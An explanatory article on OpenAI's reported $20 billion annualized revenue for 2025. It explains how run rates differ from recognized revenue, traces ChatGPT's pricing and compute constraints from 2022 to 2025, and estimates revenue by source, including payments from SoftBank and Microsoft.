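# OpenAI's $20 billion annualized revenue in 2025: the claim, the accounts behind it and what followed

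## What OpenAI announced in January 2026 and how to read it

On January 18, 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, announced in a post on the company's website that its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. A company calculates annualized revenue by taking its sales over a short recent period, usually a month, and scaling them up to twelve months. Friar also reported that OpenAI's computing capacity had grown about as fast as its revenue, and she argued that the added capacity had made the revenue growth possible.

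OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a chatbot released in 2022, and the AI models behind it. It sells monthly subscriptions to individuals and workplaces. It also sells access to its models through an API, which lets developers and companies build the models into their own software and pay by use. By August 2026 its products had more than one billion weekly users and more than two million business customers, according to Tarre (2026). OpenAI is privately held and does not publish full accounts, so outsiders know its finances from what executives choose to disclose and from leaks. Friar has been its finance chief since 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). She previously worked at Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Salesforce. According to her biography at Walmart, where she sits on the board, she was finance chief of the payments company Square when it went public in 2015 and ran the neighborhood network Nextdoor from 2018 to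 2024.

### The post of January 18

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) first described how people use ChatGPT. Students had used it for homework and parents for household budgets, she wrote, and then people began using it at work for drafts, spreadsheets and code. She concluded that what OpenAI charges should rise with the value its models deliver. OpenAI started with consumer subscriptions, then added workplace subscriptions and charges based on use. Its API business served companies that wanted the models inside their own products.

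PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025* lists the prices in force that week. Go, a plan OpenAI had just brought to the United States, cost $8 a month, and the older Plus and Pro plans cost $20 and $200. These flat fees fit Friar's rule only loosely, since a Plus subscriber pays $20 whether ChatGPT saves her an hour or a week that month. API spending fits it better. Friar wrote that this spending grows in proportion to the "outcomes delivered", which is slightly overstated because it grows with use, and developers pay for a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

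She then extended the rule to shopping and advertising. People come to ChatGPT to decide what to buy or where to go, she argued, and an offer is valuable at that moment if it is useful and clearly labeled. Friar listed a free tier supported by ads and commerce among the things OpenAI operates "today", but the company had announced its ad plans only two days earlier and planned to test ads first on a limited number of American users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026).

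The post centers on a cycle that Friar called a flywheel. More compute, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models, allows more research, which yields stronger models. Stronger models make better products, which more people adopt. Adoption brings in revenue, which OpenAI spends on more compute. Friar supported the idea with three years of figures.

| Year | Annualized revenue | Computing capacity |
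|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 GW |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 GW |
| 2025 | more than $20 billion | about 1.9 GW |

The multiples Friar quoted match the table. Revenue and capacity both roughly tripled each year, and over the two years revenue grew tenfold and capacity 9.5-fold. Friar also wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute in those years would have brought customers and revenue faster. The parallel growth alone cannot establish this, since revenue may also have paid for the compute, as in the cycle she described.

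The right-hand column gives computing capacity in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. AI companies use this unit because electric power often limits how many chips a site can run. It measures the power the equipment can draw, not the number of calculations it performs. Newer chips generally do more work per watt, so OpenAI's capacity to calculate probably grew by more than 9.5 times. Friar gave a single total for each year, without separating the machines that train new models from those that answer customers. Only the machines that answer customers earn money directly.

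Friar then described how OpenAI manages this capacity. Three years earlier it had relied on one compute provider, and now it worked with several. It trains its most advanced models on premium hardware and runs high-volume, everyday work on cheaper machines. She put the resulting cost at "cents per million tokens", where a token is a word or piece of a word that a model processes. She wrote that the next products would be agents, AI systems that work continuously, remember context and act across several programs. She also expected new ways of charging. In fields such as drug discovery and energy, OpenAI might license its technology, make intellectual property agreements, or charge according to results, which she called outcome-based pricing.

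OpenAI has to commit to compute years ahead, without knowing how much demand there will be when the capacity arrives. In her passage on discipline, Friar conceded that capacity sometimes runs ahead of use and sometimes behind it. She wrote that OpenAI handles this risk by "keeping the balance sheet light", which means renting from partners instead of owning data centers, keeping contracts flexible across providers and types of hardware, and committing money in stages as demand appears.

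The post ends with a goal for 2026, "practical adoption". Friar meant narrowing the gap between what AI can already do and how people, companies and countries use it day to day, especially in health, science and business.

The post gives no figure for OpenAI's costs or losses, or for its total revenue in 2025. Its only financial figure is annualized revenue, an unusual measure of how a business is doing.

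### How a run rate works

Suppose a firm sells $1 million of software in January and increases its monthly sales by $1 million until they reach $12 million in December. It sells $78 million over the year, but its annualized revenue, or run rate, is $144 million, which is December's sales times twelve. Both numbers are correct. The run rate is what the firm would sell over the next twelve months if every month matched December, and it is higher than the year's actual sales because most months were much smaller than December.

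If sales instead fall from $12 million in January to $1 million in December, the year's total is still $78 million, but the run rate is $12 million. A run rate is therefore higher than the year's total for a growing company and lower for a shrinking one, and faster growth widens the gap. Investors in young companies still have a sensible reason to look at it, because when a firm's sales triple every year, the previous year's total is badly out of date by the time anyone has added it up.

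No accounting rule fixes how to calculate a run rate. Companies can annualize revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, as Forlini (2026) explained in Fortune in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. If the growing firm uses its last quarter rather than its last month, its run rate drops from $144 million to $132 million with no change in the business. Some companies instead add up the value of their contracts for the next twelve months, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting from October 2026.

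Annualizing revenue from a short period can also distort the figure, because it treats that period as typical of the whole year. In early December 2026, Friar put ChatGPT's advertising business at a run rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the biggest shopping days of the American year. The run rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

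We know only secondhand how OpenAI calculates its figure. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) described it as the money from active subscriptions in a given period, such as a month or a quarter, plus a projection, based on recent usage data, of how much customers will use the products over a year. Forlini reported that OpenAI declined to explain its method when Fortune asked in December 2026.

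A more exact formula has been reported for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the Claude models. Willison (2026) quoted it from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who attributed it to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. It presumably uses 28 days so that the varying lengths of months don't affect the result. With steady daily sales, multiplying February's sales by 12 would understate the annual total by about 8 percent, and multiplying March's by 12 would overstate it by about 2 percent. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the two companies annualize recent sales in roughly similar ways, so OpenAI's unpublished method may be similar to this one.

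In such a sum, subscription revenue is more reliable than usage revenue. A subscriber who paid in December will probably pay again in January, but a company that ran a large job through the API in December may not run another in January. Friar labeled her figures "ARR", which press reports expanded as "annual recurring revenue" or "annualized recurring revenue". The word "recurring" suggests income already secured, which describes subscriptions better than usage.

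Even the published figures for a single company are not always consistent. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, the most precise value available for Friar's "$20B+", and had topped $25 billion by the end of February 2026. Some weeks later OpenAI said it was taking in $2 billion a month. Martin Peers, in a column for The Information, multiplied that by twelve and got $24 billion. Rounding may well account for the billion-dollar difference. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports on a basis that would pass an audit by one of the four big accounting firms.

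### Recognized revenue, operating loss and cash burn

Auditors examine recognized revenue, which is what a company records for a completed period under accounting rules. Under these rules, a company records revenue as it delivers what it sold, regardless of when the customer pays. If a customer pays $1,200 on October 1 for a year of service, the seller recognizes $300 by December 31 and the remaining $900 the following year.

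Accounting rules also leave some room for judgment, mainly over sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. A company that reports gross records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while one that reports net records $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic reports such sales gross, OpenAI reports some of them net, and both follow American accounting standards. The choice depends on which party controls the relationship with the customer and has to deliver the product. It also affects run rates. In autumn 2026, news reports put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion and then at $50 billion. The higher figure came from an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own.

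Revenue of either kind is money coming in, before any costs. An operating loss is the amount by which a business's operating costs exceed its revenue, before interest, taxes and gains or losses on investments. OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Landymore. Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a period. Forlini cited a report by The Information in which OpenAI's cash burn forecast for all of 2026 was $45 billion.

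Operating loss and cash burn can differ widely. Paying staff in shares adds to the operating loss but uses no cash. Buying servers uses cash at once, but the accounts spread the cost over the years the servers last. Investors can use the operating loss to judge whether the business covers its costs, and the cash burn to judge how soon it will need more money. They can't judge either from a run rate, which a company can triple while both its operating loss and its cash burn get worse.

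### Why OpenAI did not earn $20 billion in 2025

Many readers took Friar's figure for OpenAI's total revenue in 2025. *OpenAI: Revenue Surpassed $20 Billion In 2025* (Chowdhry, 2026) makes this mistake in its title, but its first sentence correctly calls the figure "annualized". The mistake is easy to make because Friar wrote "$20B+ in 2025", and only the label "ARR" in front of the series shows that these are not annual totals.

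Figures already public in January 2026 ruled out the reading that OpenAI took in $20 billion during 2025. The research group Epoch AI had put the company's annualized revenue at $13 billion by August 2025. If sales did not fall during the year, no month up to August brought in more than a twelfth of that amount, so the first eight months brought in less than $8.7 billion. Even on the generous assumption that the last four months ran at the year-end pace of $21.4 billion a year, they would add only $7.1 billion. Revenue for the year therefore could not have exceeded about $15.8 billion.

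Assuming steady growth gives a more likely estimate of 2025 revenue. Sales would have had to grow about 11 percent a month to raise the run rate from $6 billion at the end of 2024 to $21.4 billion a year later, and revenue over those twelve months would total about $12.8 billion. OpenAI recognized slightly more than that, $13.07 billion, according to audited accounts that leaked in June 2026. The website AgentWiki lists the same total, rounded to $13.1 billion, beside the year-end run rate.

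Anthropic had a wider gap between recognized revenue and run rate. It recognized about $4.6 billion in 2025 and was by then quoting a run rate above $9 billion, according to documents that Bloomberg saw and 董 summarized.

Confusing run rate with recognized revenue also distorts comparisons between years. Later in 2026 Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI expected about $40 billion "in total this year", which would double its revenue. That is a doubling only if OpenAI brought in $20 billion in 2025; compared with the revenue it recognized that year, $40 billion would be a tripling. The $40 billion also looks like a run rate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue just above $40 billion in August 2026, while Bloomberg's sources expected the company to recognize about $35 billion for the full year.

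## 2022 to 2024: from a free chatbot to $6 billion a year

In 2022, three years before it recognized $13 billion in revenue, OpenAI took in $28 million and lost about $540 million, according to reporting by The Information that Taylor (2023) summarized in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*. ChatGPT was free that year, so most of the $28 million presumably came from OpenAI's API.

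The API was OpenAI's first commercial product. It opened to a small group of testers in June 2020, and The Next Web reported that they would have to choose among four price plans from that October. OpenAI (2020) said it sold access instead of publishing its models because it needed money for research, most companies could not afford to run models of that size, and it could cut off customers who misused them.

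OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview" meant to gather users' feedback and expose the model's weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it an "early demo", as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Within about two weeks it had more than a million users, and OpenAI had to pay for the computing time behind every answer. Altman described the costs as "eye-watering" and said the company would have to make money from ChatGPT at some point. Alan Cowen, a former Google researcher, told Reuters he doubted that OpenAI had ever meant to build a business on it (Dastin, Hu and Dave, *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*, 2022).

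### The plans and their prices

OpenAI first sought revenue from ChatGPT through a subscription. Hetzner (2023) reported on a premium plan in January 2023 in *ChatGPT moves to cash in on its fame*, and on February 1 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month. Subscribers got access at peak times, faster answers and early access to new features. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) that the fees would help keep the free version open to as many people as possible. Customers outside the United States could subscribe from February 10.

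The free service sometimes turned people away when it was busy, and for the first six weeks Plus subscribers were mostly paying for priority access. That changed in mid-March, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, and gave subscribers access to it.

On March 1, 2023, OpenAI also began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, through its API, for companies that wanted a chatbot inside their own products. Snapchat, Instacart and Shopify were among the early customers. The price was $0.002 per thousand tokens, a tenth of what OpenAI charged for its existing GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI could afford the cut because it had reduced the cost of running ChatGPT by 90 percent since December, according to its *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. Large customers could instead reserve machines for a fixed period, which OpenAI thought could make financial sense above roughly 450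 million tokens a day, or $900 a day at the ordinary rate. GPT-4 was much more expensive. Chowdhry gives its launch price as $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, against $2 per million for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

ChatGPT Enterprise, announced on August 28, 2023, was for large companies whose employees were already using the chatbot on their own. OpenAI wrote that teams at more than 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies had adopted ChatGPT. According to a footnote, it had counted companies with accounts registered to corporate email addresses, so a company could qualify if only a few employees had signed up. Employers had reason to want control over what their staff typed into the chatbot. In *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), OpenAI promised not to train models on customers' data. The product also gave companies a console for managing accounts and removed the limits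 on GPT-4 use.

OpenAI published no price for Enterprise and sent companies to its sales staff, as InformationWeek noted in *OpenAI’s Latest ChatGPT Enterprise Offering Targets Collaboration*. Dataconomy (2024) put the price at up to $60 per user per month, with a minimum of 150 users. At $60, the smallest contract would have cost $108,000 a year.

That left out small firms. On January 10, 2024, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Team, which they could buy online without talking to a salesperson. It cost $30 per user per month, or $25 with annual billing. OpenAI again promised not to train on business data. Team users could send more messages than Plus subscribers but still had limits.

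OpenAI's last new plan of the period, Pro, was for individuals with heavy demands. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*, reported that it launched on December 5, 2024, at $200 a month, ten times the price of Plus. Pro included unlimited use of o1, a model built to reason through hard problems, and a mode in which o1 used even more computing time on each answer. When OpenAI introduced the plan, it said that such capabilities need extra compute.

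### Who pays when customers use more

Unlike a usage fee, a subscription price doesn't rise as a customer uses the product more. Suppose a Plus subscriber paying $20 a month when GPT-4 launched received 40 answers a day from the model, each 300 tokens long, or a little over 200 words. In 30 days she would have received 360,000 tokens. At launch prices, a developer would have paid $21.60 for the same output through the API, plus a charge for the questions.

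OpenAI did not necessarily lose money on her, because the API price is not OpenAI's cost. But if both doubled their use the next month, the developer's bill would double and hers would stay at $20. OpenAI would have to cover her additional computing with its own money or with the fees of subscribers who hardly used the service.

OpenAI could protect itself against heavy use by limiting messages, as it did on Plus and Team, or by charging enough to cover unlimited use, as it tried to do with Enterprise and Pro. In early 2025 Altman floated a third approach, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman tweets delay to ChatGPT-4.5 launch*. Plus subscribers would get a monthly allowance of credits for their $20 to spend across OpenAI's products, which would have made the subscription work more like the API.

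A Plus subscriber adds $240 to OpenAI's annualized revenue. If she uses ChatGPT more, OpenAI's costs rise but its annualized revenue doesn't, unless she moves to a more expensive plan. Heavier API use raises both. API price cuts directly reduce revenue per token, so a developer who switched to the cheaper model in March 2023 had to use ten times as many tokens before OpenAI earned as much from him as before.

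### One supplier and too few machines

Throughout 2022 and 2023 OpenAI ran its products on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft had invested in the company in 2019 and 2021, and in January 2023 the two announced a third investment, worth several billion dollars. Under the agreement, Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, remained the "exclusive cloud provider" for OpenAI's research, API and products (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft also agreed to build more of the specialized supercomputers OpenAI needed (Microsoft, 2023). If those machines ran short, OpenAI could not simply rent others from Amazon or Google.

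Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, so a business that wanted GPT-4 could buy it from either company. Chowdhry notes that OpenAI's annualized revenue figures exclude what it earned by licensing its models to Microsoft. Taylor reported that Microsoft was entitled to 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion investment, though OpenAI had no profits.

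Customers could see the shortage of machines almost from the start. When OpenAI began selling ChatGPT's model to developers in March 2023, it admitted that for two months its service had been less reliably available than it should have been. Two weeks later it launched GPT-4 with a waiting list for developers and a limit on messages even for paying subscribers. AIwire (2023) reported that the company expected to be "severely capacity constrained".

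The first limit was 100 messages every four hours, according to a launch-day post in *GPT-4 is OpenAI’s most advanced system (and it's here...)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. It soon fell to 25 messages, according to an angry subscriber in another thread, *Less than 40 requests for paid service is not acceptable. GPT-4*, who also said OpenAI was warning of further cuts. By late August it was back up to 50 messages every three hours, Beebom reported, and it later dropped to 40. A forum reply written in the company's voice, in *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*, said the caps were "mainly a factor of compute scarcity" and acknowledged that some users had offered to pay for a higher limit.

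Developers waited longer than subscribers for GPT-4. OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to all existing paying customers on July 6, 2023, almost four months after the model's release, according to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023). It planned to admit new developers by the end of the month and then raise usage limits as compute allowed. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI also announced that it would retire older models in January 2024, partly to make better use of its existing capacity.

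On November 14, 2023, OpenAI stopped accepting new Plus subscribers, the clearest case from these years of the company turning away people who wanted to pay. It had held its first developer conference the week before and introduced new features, including a way for subscribers to build their own versions of ChatGPT. Altman wrote that the surge in use had "exceeded our capacity", as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023). ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by then, according to Quartz.

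Some other interruptions are weaker evidence of a shortage. On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT went down and Plus sign-ups appeared to stop, but SlashGear's *ChatGPT Servers Go Down Again, New User Signups Suspended* quotes OpenAI blaming an "unintentional reduction in available capacity", which sounds like a fault. OpenAI's *Degraded performance on ChatGPT* (2023) records that on August 31 the company limited how many people could log in while it repaired an outage, as any large website might.

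Microsoft's exclusive position loosened slightly in June 2024, when Oracle (2024) announced that its cloud would provide additional capacity for OpenAI. The three companies formally agreed to this as an extension of Azure, and OpenAI later clarified that it was still training its most advanced models in Microsoft's cloud, The Decoder reported. OpenAI did not make substantial use of other providers until 2025. Early that year, it released its new GPT-4.5 model to Pro subscribers first and made Plus subscribers wait because, Altman wrote in a post reported by Quartz, "we've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models.

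### What OpenAI expected to earn, and what it earned

Despite the shortages, OpenAI's sales far exceeded its forecasts. Dastin and colleagues reported that, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the company was telling investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion by 2024. Some large venture capital firms had declined to invest in 2022 because they doubted that OpenAI could justify a higher valuation or compete with companies like Google.

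Taylor reported that the company was taking in about $80 million a month by August 2023. If sales did not fall after that, the last five months of 2023 brought in at least $400 million, twice the $200 million forecast for the whole year. Techzine's *OpenAI reaches €1.45 billion annual revenue* made the gap look bigger by comparing the forecast with $1.6 billion, but that figure was a run rate, not revenue for the year.

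Most of the 2023 figures come from people who spoke to The Information, and Bend Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace* (2024) collects them. For 2024 the best contemporary source is a set of OpenAI's financial documents that The New York Times saw and Fortune (2024) summarized. According to these, OpenAI took in $300 million in August 2024, 18 times as much as in a month at the start of 2023. Together with Friar's later figure for the end of 2024, they give this series:

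| Date | Annualized revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | about $0.2 billion | calculated from Fortune |
| August 2023 | $1 billion | Bend Bulletin |
| October 2023 | $1.3 billion | Bend Bulletin |
| December 2023 | $1.6 billion | Bend Bulletin |
| August 2024 | $3.6 billion | calculated from Fortune |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | Friar |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the $28 million reported for all of 2022. That total averages a little over $2 million a month, while annualized revenue of $0.2 billion is about $17 million a month. Chowdhry also estimates $200 million in annualized revenue for 2022. Sales may have jumped around the turn of the year, or the documents' "start of 2023" may include the first Plus subscriptions in February. One of the figures may also be wrong.

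December 2023 matters more for Friar's argument, since she put that year's annualized revenue at $2 billion. She may have rounded $1.6 billion to the nearest billion or calculated the figure differently. If $1.6 billion is more accurate, revenue grew more than twelvefold by the end of 2025 instead of tenfold, which matches the 9.5-fold growth in computing capacity less closely.

OpenAI took in less than $6 billion in 2024. The documents put expected revenue for the year at $3.7 billion, including $2.7 billion from ChatGPT. That estimate is compatible with Friar's run rate, since steady growth between the points in the table gives about $3.5 billion. On either figure, revenue was more than three times what OpenAI had told investors to expect two years earlier. The company also expected to lose $5 billion, not counting pay in shares, and its biggest cost was the computing power it bought from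 Microsoft. Outsiders first saw audited figures in June 2026.

The documents included a revenue forecast of $11.6 billion for 2025, and OpenAI planned to raise ChatGPT's fees in the years ahead. The company beat that forecast by about $1.5 billion, and a Plus subscription still cost $20 a month at the end of the year.

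## 2025: who paid OpenAI and for what

Individual ChatGPT subscribers paid roughly three-fifths of the $13.07 billion in revenue OpenAI recognized in 2025. Companies and other organizations paid the rest, through workplace subscriptions, the API and a few large agreements. OpenAI has not published the full split, so these shares are estimates. The best starting point is Friar's 2026 statement, reported in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, that business clients made up 40 percent of revenue. She expected their share to grow during 2026. If it was already growing in 2025, the average for that year was somewhat below 40 percent.

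### How revenue grew during the year

OpenAI brought in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, 16 percent more than in all of 2024, according to shareholder disclosures that The Information reported. Subtracting that from the audited total leaves about $8.8 billion for the second half, twice as much.

In June the company said its run rate had reached $10 billion. That figure excluded Microsoft licensing revenue and large one-time deals, according to a CNBC report that Willison quoted. The audited total includes both. CNBC put the 2024 run rate at $5.5 billion, below the $6 billion Friar later gave.

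July was OpenAI's first month with $1 billion in revenue, Friar told CNBC, according to The Decoder. The Decoder credited most of the growth to paid ChatGPT subscriptions, especially since the launch of GPT-5, but GPT-5 came out in August and can't have contributed to July's revenue. In November, sources told Reuters they expected a run rate of about $20 billion by the end of the year, in a story carried by Cyprus Mail (2025). RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue* reports that The Information later put the year-end figure at $21.4 billion.

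| Period or date | Amount | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | about $4.3 billion | revenue for the period | The Information |
| June | $10 billion | run rate | CNBC, in Willison |
| July | $1 billion | revenue for the month | Friar, in The Decoder |
| August | $13 billion | run rate | Epoch AI |
| End of December | $21.4 billion | run rate | The Information, in RTÉ |
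| Full year | $13.07 billion | recognized revenue | audited accounts |

These figures are consistent, although they came from different people at different times. Revenue averaged about $720 million a month in the first half, between the $500 million implied by a $6 billion run rate at the start of the year and July's $1 billion. It averaged about $1.46 billion a month in the second half, between July's figure and the $1.78 billion implied by the year-end run rate. TechSpot described monthly revenue at the end of 2025 as approaching $2 billion, a generous rounding of that $1.78 billion.

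### Consumer subscriptions

About 35 million people, roughly 5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, paid for Plus or Pro in July 2025, according to The Information. Cyprus Mail noted that Reuters could not verify the number. It is plausible, because at $20 each, 35 million subscribers would have paid $700 million that month, or 70 percent of OpenAI's revenue in its first $1 billion month. OpenAI had expected ChatGPT, including workplace plans, to supply 73 percent of its 2024 revenue.

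If July was a typical month, subscribers would have paid $8.4 billion over the year at $20 a month. Friar's split implies slightly less, since 60 percent of $13.07 billion is $7.8 billion. The true list-price total should also be higher than $8.4 billion, because some of the 35 million paid $200 for Pro. Small changes in what people pay move the result a good deal:

| Assumption about the 35 million subscribers | Revenue over twelve months |
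|---|---|
| All pay $20 a month | $8.4 billion |
| 1 percent pay $200 for Pro, the rest $20 | $9.2 billion |
| One in ten gets three months free | $8.2 billion |
| One in ten pays half price | $8.0 billion |
| 3 million pay $5 instead of $20 | $7.9 billion |

If 1 percent of subscribers were on Pro, discounts and free months would have to take about 15 percent off list prices to bring $9.2 billion down to $7.8 billion, which seems like a lot. July may instead have had more subscribers than the average month, or businesses may have paid less than 40 percent of the year's revenue and consumers more than $7.8 billion.

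The Information obtained forecasts that OpenAI made at the start of 2026, which allow a second check for the end of 2025. OpenAI expected subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, to grow about 36-fold to 112 million during 2026, and Plus subscribers to fall 80 percent to about 9 million. Those figures imply that it had about 45 million Plus subscribers and 3 million Go subscribers at the end of 2025. It expected 122 million consumer subscribers in all by the end of 2026, which leaves about a million for Pro. Since it also expected Pro subscribers to double, it had perhaps half a million of them at the end of 2025.

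At list prices, Plus subscribers were paying $900 million a month, Pro subscribers about $100 million, and Go subscribers, at roughly $5 each, about $15 million. That comes to $12.2 billion a year. Friar's 60 percent of the $21.4 billion run rate is $12.8 billion, so this time the list-price estimate is about 5 percent too low. Rounding in the forecasts could easily account for the difference, and it makes both checks too imprecise to measure OpenAI's discounts.

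Go hardly affected revenue in 2025, but its later effect depended on who bought it. A free user who takes Go at $5 a month adds $60 a year, while a Plus subscriber who switches to it reduces revenue by $180. OpenAI therefore needs three new Go customers to make up for each downgrade, unless it also earns money from Go users in other ways. In its forecasts for 2026, OpenAI assumed tens of millions of downgrades, with advertising making up the difference.

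Subscription revenue was small relative to ChatGPT's audience because most users paid nothing. If 35 million paying users were 5 percent of weekly users, the other 665 million used it for free, and subscriptions at $20 a month brought in an average of $1 a month per weekly user.

### Workplace subscriptions and the API

OpenAI had three million paying business users by June 2025, up from two million in February, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI hits 3 million business subscribers*. The count covered ChatGPT Enterprise, Team and the university version, Edu. Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, said growth among individual users had helped the workplace products, presumably because people who liked ChatGPT at home wanted it at work. By February 2026 OpenAI had more than nine million paying business users, according to Chowdhry.

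If the number grew evenly between these dates, it averaged about 4.3 million over 2025. At $25 a month each, Team's price with annual billing, the total for the year would be $1.3 billion. At $60, which Dataconomy reported as Enterprise's top price, it would be $3.1 billion. Employers probably paid something in between for most of these users, though universities and very large companies may have paid less than $25.

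The API is the least documented part of the business, and we can only estimate its revenue by subtraction. If consumers paid $7.8 billion to $8.4 billion, workplaces $1.3 billion to $3.1 billion, and Microsoft $0.3 billion, then $1.3 billion to $3.6 billion remains for the API and custom work.

A figure from PYMNTS may narrow this range. PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in 2025, which is too low for the whole company but could be right for ChatGPT alone, including the workplace plans. ChatGPT would then account for 77 percent of revenue, close to its 73 percent in the 2024 documents, and everything else would account for $3.1 billion, or $2.8 billion without Microsoft.

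| Source of revenue | Estimate for 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $7.8–8.4 billion | Friar's split; July subscribers at $20 |
| Workplace subscriptions | $1.3–3.1 billion | business users at $25 to $60 |
| API and custom work | $1.3–3.6 billion | what remains |
| Microsoft | $0.3 billion | audited accounts |

The estimates in the table are for full-year revenue, not run rates. They leave out advertising, which OpenAI did not begin testing until 2026. Payments from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, fall somewhere in the workplace and API rows.

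### The payments from SoftBank and Microsoft

SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid it $303 million, according to audited documents that Zitron (2026) describes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron does not say what either company bought. In *OpenAI, adding it up*, the newsletter writer capefearadvisors counts both payments as part of the $13.07 billion in revenue and calls them related-party transactions, meaning deals between a company and people or firms closely tied to it, such as large shareholders. On that reading, the two investors supplied 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

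When a customer with no other interest in OpenAI pays $60 for a ChatGPT seat, the payment is evidence that the customer thinks the seat is worth that much. A large shareholder has a second reason to buy, because higher revenue can raise the value of its shares. SoftBank invested $7.5 billion in OpenAI in April 2025 and $22.5 billion more later that year, which brought its stake to about 11 percent, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI's revenue excludes that $30 billion but includes any money SoftBank spends on OpenAI's software.

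In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about 34 times its annualized revenue of $25 billion. At that ratio, an extra dollar of annual sales would add $34 to the company's value and about $3.70 to the value of SoftBank's stake. SoftBank could therefore gain more on paper than it spent on OpenAI's software, even if the software were useless to it. This makes the purchase weaker evidence of demand, though it doesn't show that SoftBank bought anything it didn't want.

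On February 3, 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank announced that SoftBank would spend $3 billion a year to use OpenAI's products across its companies, which include the chip designer Arm. SoftBank Group (2025) said the money would pay for existing tools for employees, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, and for "Cristal intelligence", AI agents built around each company's own systems and data. SoftBank's telecom subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., planned to automate more than 100 million workflows. OpenAI and SoftBank would also set up a joint venture, each owning half, to sell Cristal intelligence to large Japanese companies.

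The joint venture did not launch until November 5, 2025. Its product was now spelled "Crystal intelligence", and SoftBank Corp. was to be the first user, with sales to other customers planned for 2026. According to SoftBank Group's announcement, the group's employees had already made about 2.5 million custom versions of ChatGPT for internal use. In a February 2026 release (SoftBank, 2026), Colin Jarvis, who leads the OpenAI engineers who work inside customers' businesses, said the two companies had deployed agents that would increase revenue for SoftBank's main business and the joint venture.

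The joint venture had no product on sale, so the 2025 payments were presumably for SoftBank's own use and for development work. Ordinary ChatGPT seats can account for only a small part of them. At $60 a month, $867 million would pay for 1.2 million seats for a full year, and SoftBank's companies employ far fewer people than that. The rest must have gone on API use, custom systems or something the companies have not described. Neither company published prices for the individual items.

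SoftBank also paid less than a third of the $3 billion it had announced. That counts against the suspicion that it was buying software to inflate OpenAI's revenue, because it had a public reason to spend far more. Friar's $20 billion claim doesn't depend on SoftBank's payments either. If OpenAI included them in its run rate and SoftBank spread them evenly over the year, removing them would lower the run rate from $21.4 billion to about $20.5 billion.

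Microsoft's $303 million is probably OpenAI's share of money that other customers paid. Chowdhry notes that OpenAI records some of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models net. In that case, the customers spent more than $303 million, and their demand didn't depend on Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Friar's figure probably didn't include this money, because OpenAI's run rate leaves out Microsoft licensing. OpenAI paid Microsoft far more that year, $17.2 billion, mostly for computing.

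### How Anthropic's customers differed

Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses that paid by usage. Sacra's *Anthropic*, using figures from the company's prospectus, puts its 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion, about a third of OpenAI's. The gap would be larger if Anthropic's revenue excluded the share that cloud providers keep when they sell its models.

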